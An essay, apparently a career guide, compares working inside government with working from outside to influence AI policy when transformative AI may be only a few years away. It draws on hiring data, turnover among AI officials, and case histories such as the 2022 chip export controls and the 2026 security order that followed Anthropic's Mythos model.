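# Joining government or working from outside: which influences AI policy sooner when time is short

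## What are the routes, and why does the time available matter?

Governments affect how companies build and use artificial intelligence by passing laws, funding research, controlling exports and testing models. People who want a say in those choices can work in government, for example in a congressional office or a federal agency, or try to persuade it from outside, at a think tank, campaign group, AI company or newspaper. These jobs differ in pay, hours and politics, and in how soon the person who takes one can change anything. That timing matters more if the main decisions about AI will come within a few years.

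The *inside route* means paid work in a government body. It includes political appointees, who usually leave with the administration that chose them or earlier; civil servants, the career officials who normally stay when administrations change; legislative staff; and fellows whom an outside programme places in a government office. A congressional staffer spends the week briefing a member, meeting lobbyists and drafting letters and amendments, on AI and several unrelated subjects. Staffers commonly work more than 60 hours a week while Congress is in session, according to *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. An agency official may spend the same week on a single rule or set of tests. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, measure what new systems can do and look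 for ways people could misuse them.

The *outside route* means work meant to influence policy from a think tank, advocacy group, AI company or newsroom. A think tank researcher studies a question, writes up the findings and takes them to officials who might use them. A campaigner meets legislators and gets their constituents to call them. Policy staff at an AI company comment on draft bills and explain the company's models to officials. A reporter interviews people, obtains documents and publishes stories.

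Many people work both inside and outside government at different points in their careers. New administrations recruit from think tanks that share their politics, and many junior congressional staff started at think tanks. So the choice is about where to work for the next few years, which matter more when time is short.

### How much time there may be

*Transformative AI* is AI able to change society as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating most research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of AI progress, predicts that the impact of superhuman AI will exceed that of the industrial revolution within a decade. A *short timeline* is an expectation that transformative AI will arrive within about five years, which for someone deciding in December 2026 means by the end of 2031.

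Forecasters date different events. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, uses the year in which AI can do all of AI research and development, and compares 2027, 2035 and 2045. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several other events people may have in mind, including the first large effects in the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point is the deadline for a policy career, because even a good law would come too late after it. It could pass while most of the economy still looks ordinary.

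The best recent evidence on the pace of AI development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on about 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's finding that the past year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR tentatively guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

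The doubling is a central guess with a wide range around it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and an estimate of 1.4 times when the sample includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

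Forecasters still shortened their timelines quickly. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given only even odds of this happening before 2029. In the update, they also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

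Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are updating too fast. People with long timelines mostly doubt the step from an automated AI researcher to a system that beats experts at nearly everything. That step may depend on data that someone has to collect in the outside world, and METR's evidence has no bearing on it, because METR measured progress towards automating AI research. This seems right, but it should reassure policy workers less than forecasters, because anyone who wants rules on how companies use AI to build AI needs them before the automated researcher exists, whatever happens next. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it collapses should the crucial events come later.

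"Short" therefore covers anything from one year to five, and how a person can best contribute varies considerably across that range. Forethought argues that strategies with a slow payoff, such as backing candidates for junior offices in the hope that they rise, are worth most on longer timelines. It also offers a rough test for where work to prevent an AI takeover does most good. It estimates that the future, setting aside takeover, is worth some 30–50% more if full automation of AI research comes in 2035 rather than 2027. On the upper figure, someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 case to have more leverage there. This comparison does not include how likely each case is, which has to be considered separately. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start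 at once have more leverage in the 2027 case, but does not extend that judgement to people who still need training.

The usual advice to newcomers in policy is to build *career capital* first, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that lead to later jobs. 80,000 Hours gives the same advice, but for people who expect the key decisions within three to five years, it recommends shorter master's degrees over doctorates and law degrees, fellowships that place people in government quickly, and congressional staff jobs. It makes a further exception for anyone highly confident that human-level AI is fairly likely by 2027, since investing in a later career may not be worthwhile for them at all. A reader who fully accepts the forecast from Lifland and colleagues nearly fits that exception.

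### Power, and the moments when it counts

*Formal power* is legal authority to make rules, spend money, issue licenses, prosecute or sign orders. For example, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced AI chips American companies may sell abroad and to whom, and a company that ignores its decision breaks the law.

*Informal power* is influence without legal authority, gained through advice, trust, agenda-setting or publicity. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy used this power to bring agencies together on methods for managing AI risk and evaluating models. The office did not control the agencies' money, but 80,000 Hours credits it with helping to shape how they used their resources. Think tanks that officials trust also have this kind of power.

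Most people in government have no legal authority of their own. A Senate staffer cannot vote, and an analyst at the export-control bureau drafts rules that somebody else signs. But they work close to the person who can act, and they have information that outsiders lack. For most job-seekers, then, both routes mean advising the people who decide, either as a colleague or from outside government.

Both kinds of advice matter much more at some times than at others. The standard account comes from political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which examines how an idea's time comes. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his framework in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* as a way to explain policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon described three largely separate streams. In the problem stream,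 events and reports persuade people that something needs fixing. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often for years and whether or not anyone has asked for them. The politics stream includes elections, public mood and the balance of forces in a legislature.

A *policy window* is a short period in which an issue has official attention and change is easier than usual. It opens when the three streams meet. Suppose that criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital network, a draft bill on testing such models has stalled in committee, and a new majority wants to look active. Any one of these alone would probably produce nothing. Together they give someone who knows the bill a chance to present it as a solution. Kingdon called people who do this *policy entrepreneurs*.

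Policy windows also close, usually because the crisis passes, the problem looks solved, a key official leaves, or no single proposal wins out, according to a summary of Kingdon's work at the Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners. Signé (2026) points out in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* that officials have time for only some of the problems before them, and that some policies reach the agenda but are never adopted.

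In past windows, Congress has sometimes acted within months. It passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly widened surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, his novel about the Chicago stockyards. Few people could find a job, learn it and write a serious proposal in either period. The biosecurity specialists who became trusted advisers almost overnight when COVID-19 arrived had worked on the subject for years. In Kingdon's account, the advantage goes to people who are already in place with something ready, and they need not work in government. His chapter on participants outside government is titled "Outside of Government, But Not Just Looking In".

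### Four intervals between a choice and its effect

The time between choosing a route and seeing a result has four parts: getting the post, learning the work, waiting for a decision, and putting the decision into effect. The first three are the *payoff delay*, the time from choosing a route to first being able to affect a decision that matters. A route can be quick in one part and slow in another.

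People can generally start work sooner outside government. Federal agencies hire slowly and many of their jobs require a security clearance, although congressional offices and fellowships can be much faster. Jobs at think tanks and newspapers also depend on vacancies, and these employers have favoured candidates. But a person can publish an analysis of a bill without being hired, whereas drafting an export rule requires a government job.

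The time it takes to learn the work is harder to compare. Congressional offices give junior staff broad portfolios, so they quickly learn how bills move and who can stop them, but have little time for AI. White House staff have mostly learned this elsewhere before they arrive. An outsider can specialise in AI from the first day but needs time to earn a hearing, since officials have no duty to read a think tank's report. 80,000 Hours observes that the most effective think tanks build trust with staff and officials so that they can put research in front of the right person at the right moment. A newcomer who counts only the weeks it takes to write a report will underestimate how long this route takes.

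People who take a government post may then have to wait for a chance to use it, because they depend on what reaches their office. If a staffer's party is in the minority, their boss may be unable to move a bill until after an election. Stand-alone bills rarely pass in Congress, so most proposals have to wait to be added to the annual budget or defence bill, and the Texas legislature does most of its work in five months every two years. An outsider can take the same proposal to whichever legislature or agency is acting at the time, and can use publicity to try to bring a decision forward. But outsiders may learn of a decision only after officials have settled it, which is one reason 80,000 Hours calls the impact of think tanks and advocacy groups "lumpy", meaning occasionally very high but mostly sporadic and hard to predict.

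A decision still has to take effect. A president can change some policies overnight by executive order, but a statute usually needs money, staff and detailed rules. Agencies settle much of what a law means in practice, so civil servants keep their influence after public attention has moved on. Outsiders can comment on draft rules, sue, or expose a failure, but they rarely write the rules themselves. A new administration can also reverse decisions, as the Trump administration did in 2025 when it rolled back the Biden administration's broad restrictions on exports of advanced chips and AI hardware. On a short timeline, the delay between decision and effect leaves less time to influence policy, because a rule that needs a year to take effect has to pass a year before anyone needs it.

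### The two rival claims

The two main claims about which route to choose could both be true, even though they sound opposed, because one is about how soon a person can start to have influence and the other is about who has influence at the end.

One claim is that **outsiders can shape policy sooner**. The best argument for it is that officials have little time to think and will use work that is ready when they need it. An outsider can supply that work without waiting for a vacancy, a clearance or an election. They can work full time on AI, choose the question that matters most, and change focus when policymaking shifts from Washington to a state capital. If transformative AI is two years away, someone who spends the first year waiting to be hired has lost half the available time.

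Dated cases would support this claim if they showed a group starting work on a proposal and, within a year or two, a legislature or agency adopting something recognisably the group's that officials would not have reached alone. The cases would have to include newcomers, because if the outsiders who succeed quickly are mostly former officials, their speed comes partly from their earlier years inside government. Evidence that most campaigns fail or take many years would count against the claim, even if a few famous ones were fast.

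The other claim is that **only people in office can act when decisions are made**. Outsiders can advise, but officials sign the orders, and few people are involved in an emergency. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy ordered a naval quarantine and negotiated with the Soviet leader over 13 days without convening Congress to debate the response. President Bush signed an order creating sanctions to freeze terrorists' assets 12 days after the 2001 attacks. 80,000 Hours judges that the White House is one of the only places in government that could respond within hours to a fast-moving AI crisis. An outsider with a better plan would not be in the meetings, and without a security clearance might not know what the emergency was.

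This claim would be stronger if there were decisions that depended on what a particular official did within days, using information or authority that outsiders lacked. It would also be stronger if good proposals had failed because nobody in office would push for them. It would be weaker if officials at the decisive moment mostly signed what outsiders had written for them, or if superiors overruled people who held the right post and saw the danger.

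## How quickly can someone get into a government post that matters, and how long do they stay?

To be in office when a decision is made, someone has to get the post in time and keep it until then. Getting in can take anywhere from a few weeks to several years. Staying can also be difficult. Chris Fall ran CAISI for about three months in 2026, and several other officials who worked on AI left within about a year.

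### Federal agencies

US federal agencies took 101 days to fill a job in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026). The office, which sets federal hiring policy, wants to cut this to 80 days. The count normally runs from when a manager confirms the need for a new employee to when that person starts, so the successful applicant waits somewhat less than 101 days. But the figure excludes failed applications, and many people make several. 80,000 Hours warns that applicants may wait months just to hear back.

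Jobs that need a security clearance can take much longer to get. Most White House posts require one, as do many agency posts in defence, intelligence and foreign policy, and 80,000 Hours puts the wait at anything from a few months to more than a year. Past drug use or worrying foreign ties can make a clearance harder to get. People can't apply for one in advance, because an employer has to sponsor the application. Someone who applies in December 2026 for a job with a slow clearance could still be waiting at the end of 2027. Federal News Network's *Federal hiring reform will stall at the HR-Personnel Security handoff* (2026), a commentary with links to a consultancy, argues that this vetting will hold up the government's attempts to hire faster. The consultancy may well have something to sell, but the point seems right, since choosing a candidate three weeks sooner helps little if the background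 check takes ten months.

There are also fewer jobs to apply for. FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals; Agencies to Review Senior Executive Staffing* reports that about 317,000 federal employees left in 2025 and agencies hired about 68,000. That is between four and five departures for every hire, compared with OPM's target of four. A hiring freeze limited agencies to filling posts they considered critical. According to one analysis, agencies later refilled 20,600 of the jobs vacated under the deferred resignation programmes, which let staff resign but stay on the payroll for some months (described in Newhouse 2026, *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*). OPM disputed the analysis and pointed out that it also showed about 85% of the vacated jobs still unfilled.

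The government is recruiting again, at least for some kinds of work. In August 2026, OPM told agencies to put technology workers at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early in their careers, as Newhouse (2026) reports in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*. In November, OPM's director and the transportation secretary urged students at a Texas university to consider federal careers, but Newhouse (2026) found in *OPM's federal hiring push runs up against young workers' waning interest* that the campaign was struggling because young workers were losing interest. A young engineer who wants a federal job may therefore face less competition than one would expect from the 2025 figures.

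Career posts have also become somewhat more political. The government's template *Staffing Plan* (2025) directs agencies to place new career staff in areas that match the administration's priorities. It also provides for a hiring committee in each agency, and OPM (2026) expects those committees to review and approve selections, subject to the laws on merit-based hiring. Civil servants are still formally nonpartisan, but an applicant whose AI work conflicts with the president's programme now has to get past this committee too, which adds time even if it approves them.

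80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step into AI policy, because promotion to a senior post usually takes a long time. It makes exceptions for people who are already fairly senior or have a lot of relevant experience from elsewhere. But it also argues that people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference, because decision-makers often defer to agency experts and congressional staff.

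Some junior jobs are much closer to a decision than others. A new specialist who tests models at CAISI may produce a result that a cabinet secretary wants the same week. An analyst of the same grade in a large department may need five other people to approve a memo before anyone with authority reads it. When time is short, who reads the work matters more than the grade of the post.

### Congress, and the openings in January 2027

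Congress offers the fastest promotion to people who start with no experience. 80,000 Hours estimates that a strong performer could go from intern to an influential policy role in two to three years, and most jobs there require few formal credentials. The estimate comes without figures on how many interns get that far. Interns spend much of their time answering phones rather than working on AI.

On this estimate, an intern who starts in January 2027 would reach an influential role between January 2029 and January 2030. That fits within a five-year timeline but is much too late if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027. People who already know a lot about AI, law or legislative procedure can sometimes skip the entry-level jobs. 80,000 Hours thinks people more often overestimate than underestimate how long they need to become useful in AI policy. It suggests joining the personal staff of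 a member who is active on AI, then moving to a committee, where staff do more of the drafting.

The November 2026 elections have made this route more attractive for Democrats. Their party takes control of both houses in January 2027, and will then chair the committees and decide which bills come to a vote. The majority party usually gets about two-thirds of a House committee's staff budget, so Democrats will be hiring for committee posts while Republican committee staff look for work elsewhere. Each new House member also starts with no staff and can hire up to 18 permanent employees.

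Much of this hiring happens between the election and the first few months of the new Congress, so a newcomer has little time to prepare. The obvious candidates are people who have worked for Democratic members and staff from winning campaigns. But committees that want to hold hearings on AI will need people who understand the subject, and few experienced staffers do. A Democratic AI specialist at a think tank probably has a better chance of a good committee job in early 2027 than at any time since the party last held either chamber.

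A congressional staffer's job depends largely on whether their boss wins re-election. Someone who joins a House office in January 2027 has just under two years before the November 2028 election, which could remove their boss or end their party's majority. An intern who needs three years to gain influence could lose the job before then.

### Fellowships and temporary loans

Outside programmes that place fellows in government offices usually pay for the posts too. The host office then needs no vacancy or money for a salary, so it can take someone it could not otherwise hire. 80,000 Hours notes that fellows can also bypass many of the usual hiring hurdles. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with expertise in AI and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices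 for about a year.

Fellowships are probably the fastest dependable way into Washington for a technical expert without political contacts. A successful applicant could plausibly be working on bills within a year of applying. The programmes are competitive, though, and they recruit in cohorts, so someone who has just missed a deadline may wait months for the next. Many of the fellowships 80,000 Hours discusses require an advanced degree. A fellow who goes to an agency may still need a security clearance, and fellows who want to stay on must find a regular job before the placement ends. The Presidential Management Fellowship is unlikely to be an option because President Trump ordered its closure in February 2025, although 80,000 Hours still lists it.

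Officials can also bring in people they know on temporary terms. Jason Matheny, who founded a technology think tank at Georgetown University, held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that he used a little-known law to hire outside staff. He and the people he hired had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the newspaper reports that critics saw this as a conflict of interest. Such arrangements are quick, but only for people a senior official already trusts. They can also do lasting political damage, as in this case, where the *Examiner* published its story almost four years after Matheny left.

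### State governments and Britain's AI Security Institute

State jobs are generally easier to get than federal ones. 80,000 Hours says that applicants face less competition, start sooner and often take on more responsibility early, though it gives no figure in days. State offices also tend to have fewer staff with technical knowledge, so one capable person can matter more than in Washington. But contacts made in Sacramento or Albany may be of little use to people who later want to move elsewhere.

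In state government, it matters a lot when someone starts. The Texas legislature's next two regular sessions begin in January 2027 and in 2029. If timelines are short, someone who arrives in Austin next summer may have missed the only session before transformative AI. California's legislature meets every year, and the state gets a new governor in January 2027 because Gavin Newsom could not run again. New governors appoint new advisers, some of whom will handle AI. Some legislative jobs last only for a session, which suits people who don't want to commit to one place for years.

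Britain built a government AI body by hiring specialists directly. When Ian Hogarth became chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023, the department that housed it had one full-time researcher working on the most advanced AI. Less than twelve weeks later, his first progress report described a growing team of researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience. That team became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and is now called the AI Security Institute. The institute advertises its own vacancies and has offered researchers up to about £145,000 a year, far more than most civil servants earn.

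For a technical specialist with the right to work in Britain, this is a much shorter route than an ordinary civil service career, because they start as an expert in a small organisation without needing to be promoted first. It is hard to say how much of the early speed would apply today, because the taskforce was new, had money and the prime minister's backing, and was hiring ahead of an international summit in November 2023. Applicants still have to pass security checks and meet nationality rules, although the British civil service accepts many Commonwealth and Irish citizens as well as British ones.

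### When governments appoint outsiders directly

All the routes so far involve an application. But some outsiders become well enough known that a government asks them to join, and their cases are the best evidence that someone without a government career can get a senior post within months.

Dean Ball began writing *Hyperdimensional*, a newsletter on AI policy, in January 2024. About 15 months later, in April 2025, he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser on AI. He worked on the administration's AI Action Plan, which was published that July, and left in August. He started the newsletter and left the White House within 20 months, about as long as some people wait for a government job and a security clearance.

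Hogarth entered government even faster. On 13 April 2023 the *Financial Times* published his essay arguing that companies racing to build what he called "God-like AI" were taking large risks without enough oversight. The British government announced £100 million for its AI taskforce on 24 April and named him as chair on 18 June, nine weeks after the essay appeared.

The route is slower than these figures suggest. Ball had spent years at right-leaning policy organisations, including the Hoover Institution, before he began the newsletter, and he wrote it while a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. He opposed California's main AI safety bill of 2024, as did many Republicans and technology investors. Hogarth had co-founded a music company, Songkick, in 2007, invested in dozens of AI start-ups and co-written a widely read annual report on AI since 2018. Both men had a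 reputation, contacts and a record of sound work before a final piece of public writing got them noticed. Measured from when they began to acquire these, the payoff delay was closer to a decade than a year.

They also needed a vacancy at the right time, which neither could have planned on. Ball joined the Trump White House after the election of November 2024, and a Democratic president would probably have chosen somebody else. Hogarth's essay came out 11 days before the government announced the taskforce that needed a chair.

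The examples are also very selective. People know about Ball and Hogarth because they got the jobs, and there is no list of good newsletter writers whom no government contacted. Such posts are also few. 80,000 Hours counts about 225 political appointments in the Executive Office of the President and roughly 4,000 across the executive branch, covering every subject from farming to nuclear weapons. It describes them as an unlikely first career move for anyone without unusually good connections. The Senate must confirm the most senior appointees, which adds time.

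Other recent AI appointees resemble Ball and Hogarth in this respect. Sriram Krishnan, who became Trump's senior White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Constantin 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*). Arvind Raman, who took over from him as acting head of CAISI, had been dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST 2026). Direct appointment is fast for people who are already credible candidates. A recent graduate can infer very little from this about their own chances, except perhaps that junior think tank researchers sometimes follow a senior colleague into a new administration.

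### Party, citizenship and company ties

A person's political record can determine which posts are open to them. 80,000 Hours warns that for many roles, people with past links to one party, including donations, can effectively work only for that party. Federal campaign records name anyone who gives a candidate more than $200, so even a small donation can be easy to find years later. Joining a party's student group or registering as its supporter can also matter, especially for posts with strict vetting. The same ties help with jobs in that party.

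Unless something unexpected happens, between January 2027 and January 2029 Republicans will fill the political posts in the executive branch and Democrats will fill the majority's staff jobs in Congress. People with a clear record on either side can work out fairly quickly where to apply. People with no record have more options in principle, but may find that neither party regards them as one of its own, so civil service posts and nonpartisan fellowships suit them better. Switching sides is hard in Congress, where staff almost always choose one party and stay with it.

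Most federal jobs require US citizenship, and only citizens can get a security clearance. Some congressional offices can employ people with green cards, though 80,000 Hours says these jobs are even harder to get without citizenship. Many think tanks are open to non-citizens. A foreign researcher in Washington may therefore have only the outside route, whatever their view of timelines.

Having worked for an AI company can also be a barrier, even though it gives people technical knowledge that governments lack. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, then dropped him in favour of Fall. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a department official told The Daily Signal only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*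 reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. The two accounts differ on whether he had properly taken up the job, but in both he lost it within days of being selected, despite his excellent technical credentials. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic two months earlier, and a year before that his background might have mattered much less.

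### How long officials stay

Political appointees rarely stay long. The table lists seven US officials who had a role in AI policy, or in access to the people who made it, and have since left.

| Official | Post | Period | Approximate stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Senior White House roles | March 2021 to June 2022 | 15 months |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | February 2024 to February 2025 | 12 months |
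| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | January 2025 to November 2026 | 22 months |
| Sriram Krishnan | White House AI adviser | Early 2025 to June 2026 | 17 months |
| Dean Ball | White House science office adviser | April to August 2025 | 4 months |
| Collin Burns | Chosen as CAISI director | April 2026 | Days |
| Chris Fall | Director, CAISI | April to July 2026 | 3 months |

The median stay in the table is 12 months. This overstates turnover because the table includes only officials who have left. Michael Kratsios, for example, was still running the White House science office in October 2026, after more than a year and a half. But broader data also show high turnover. Kathryn Dunn Tenpas of the Brookings Institution, who tracks the president's most senior staff outside the cabinet, found turnover of 92% over Trump's first term.

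Officials left for different reasons. A Commerce official told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, though his departure looked abrupt from outside. Ball left soon after his main project was finished. He has described White House days that could turn without warning from very busy to a level of pressure that outsiders cannot imagine, and few people keep that up for years. Krishnan gave no reason when he announced his departure in June 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

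Someone who holds the right post for only a few months can still be present for a decision that matters. During Fall's three months, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models and lifted them about two weeks later, after CAISI researchers had tested the company's safeguards. But no one could have known in April that the decision would come in those months. A person who stays 15 months is absent for more than half of any three-year period in which such a decision might come.

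The loss of a senior official can also affect people who keep their jobs. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, did not usually deal with AI day to day, but when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector, she listened and helped reopen contact with the company, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). On Friday 6 November 2026, three days after Republicans lost Congress, Trump announced that Stephen Miller would replace her the following Monday, Whisnant (2026) reports in *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*. Anyone who had relied on her for access had one weekend to find it elsewhere. Trump had four chiefs of staff in his first term. Yet Wiles lasted longer than any of them, Kim (2026) notes in *Trump replaces Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff*.

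Civil servants are supposed to provide the continuity that appointees lack, but that protection was weaker than usual in 2025. Roughly a tenth of the executive branch's three million or so people left that year, although OPM attributes more than 90% of the departures to voluntary programmes and natural attrition. At NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, layoffs threatened staff in February 2025 while both bodies lacked permanent leaders. Fortune (2025) reported that NIST's director had left at the start of the year and that Kelly had announced her departure two weeks before its article appeared. NIST's Senate-confirmed successor, Raman, took office on 30 June 2026, about 18 months after his predecessor left, and three weeks later he was also acting head of CAISI.

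Even people who stay in a government post may find that the important work has moved elsewhere. By October 2026 CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration planned to transfer three of its senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The same month Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar and announced a new "Super Intelligence Force", CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The three officials stood to gain influence without applying for new jobs. A specialist who had spent 2026 getting a job at the testing centre to be near the decisions might have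 arrived just as those decisions moved to the White House.

Tenure has been more stable in Britain than in the United States, where few appointees stay on after a change of party. Hogarth was still chair of the AI institute in February 2025, 20 months after his appointment and seven months after Labour replaced the government that had chosen him.

Frequent departures open posts to outsiders with the right profile, and new officials who lack time to learn a subject need advice from people who know it. Former officials can give some of that advice. Krishnan planned to start an outside institution to keep influencing AI policy. David Sacks, Trump's first AI czar, left his White House post earlier in 2026 for the president's council of science advisers, and in July he was publicly arguing against restrictions on Chinese AI models. In June Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had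 worked with both men, was still pushing their agenda from inside, which is partly why their influence outlasted their time in office.

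## What can people in office do that outsiders cannot when a decision is made?

Only someone in office can sign an order, require an export licence or decide which AI models the government will test. A former official can still call the president, and an outsider can write an entire proposal, but an official has to put it forward. Whoever drafts the final text also makes choices that seldom reach the news, such as which agency leads the work, how long it has, and how it must define the models.

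Being in office matters more in an emergency. 80,000 Hours argues that people inside government can act when a policy window opens. When a minister or president wants options by the evening, the staff already there write them, using whatever they know that day.

Officials also turn a decision into working rules, which 80,000 Hours thinks is often a bigger bottleneck than finding good ideas. Its example is the American opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, aimed mainly at prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase. The comparison with AI is loose, since Congress was partly at fault for what it chose to target. But AI also changes quickly, and officials who write the definitions in an AI rule will probably have to rewrite them within a year or two.

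The main federal AI decisions from October 2022 to September 2026 are a reasonable test of these arguments. For most of them, it is possible to tell who drafted them, when the drafters joined government, and what they took from outside.

### Think tank analysts and the chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Bureau staff wrote the rule with officials from the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff who coordinate foreign and defence policy. Some of those officials had come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown think tank. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow there, became the NSC's senior director for technology when President Biden took office in January 2021. Saif Khan,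 one of the centre's chip analysts, had joined him by the time the rule came out.

Khan had already made the case publicly in April 2020, when he and a colleague, Carrick Flynn, published a paper urging the United States and its allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment so that China would keep depending on democracies for advanced chips. A commission that Congress had set up to study AI and national security recommended similar controls in March 2021. The rule came two and a half years after the paper and about 20 months after Chhabra's appointment.

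People outside government produced the analysis, and some of them also joined the government. The paper might have had the same effect if Khan had stayed at Georgetown, since the commission was pressing the same idea. But somebody had to defend the controls against objections from companies that sell chips to China, through months of meetings that think tank researchers do not attend.

Officials defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it could exchange data with other chips, and set the limit at 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks the chip designer Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at 400. Chinese companies could buy it legally until the Commerce Department rewrote the definition in October 2023. Officials had made the mistake, but only they could correct it, and doing so took them a year.

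The controls outlasted the administration that wrote them. In May 2025 the Trump administration cancelled a later, much broader Biden rule on chip exports but kept the 2022 restrictions. It has since loosened them. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue.

### Biden's AI order and Trump's AI Action Plan

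Biden signed a long executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, led the work. Ben Buchanan, a former Georgetown analyst who had joined the White House in 2021, was one of the main advisers.

Some of the order's content seems to have come from outside government. Politico reported that December that RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the government, had helped draft the order. The article linked RAND's advice to the requirement that developers tell the Commerce Department about their largest training runs. Matheny, the outsider with the most visible influence on the order, had worked in the White House until mid-2022, 16 months before the order, and began running RAND shortly after he left.

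The order lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. By then the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports on large training runs but had not finalized it, so the officials who spent 2024 on it had achieved little.

The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up alongside the order, did survive under a new name, CAISI. By June 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to let it test their models before release, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A new president may have found it easier to give a small technical office different priorities than to build another one.

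Trump gave his advisers 180 days from 23 January 2025 to write an AI plan. The White House science office asked the public for ideas and received more than 10,000 comments by mid-March. Dean Ball joined the office in April, after the comment period had closed, and the AI Action Plan came out on 23 July. Ball could argue for his views while the drafters were still writing, whereas any single public comment was unlikely to be read closely.

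The plan recommended more than 90 actions, including having CAISI test whether leading models threaten national security, but it had no legal force of its own. The White House still mentioned it almost a year later in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). That is only weak evidence that the plan will last, since the same president was in office.

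### The order that followed Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, suggested companies might have to prove new models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

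Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) reports that Bessent worked on the AI security order with Susie Wiles, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. All four had taken office in 2025. The White House had no time to recruit anyone for the job, so the response depended on who was already there.

The officials were not especially quick, however. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a turf dispute in which Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that officials from several departments then spent weeks negotiating the text.

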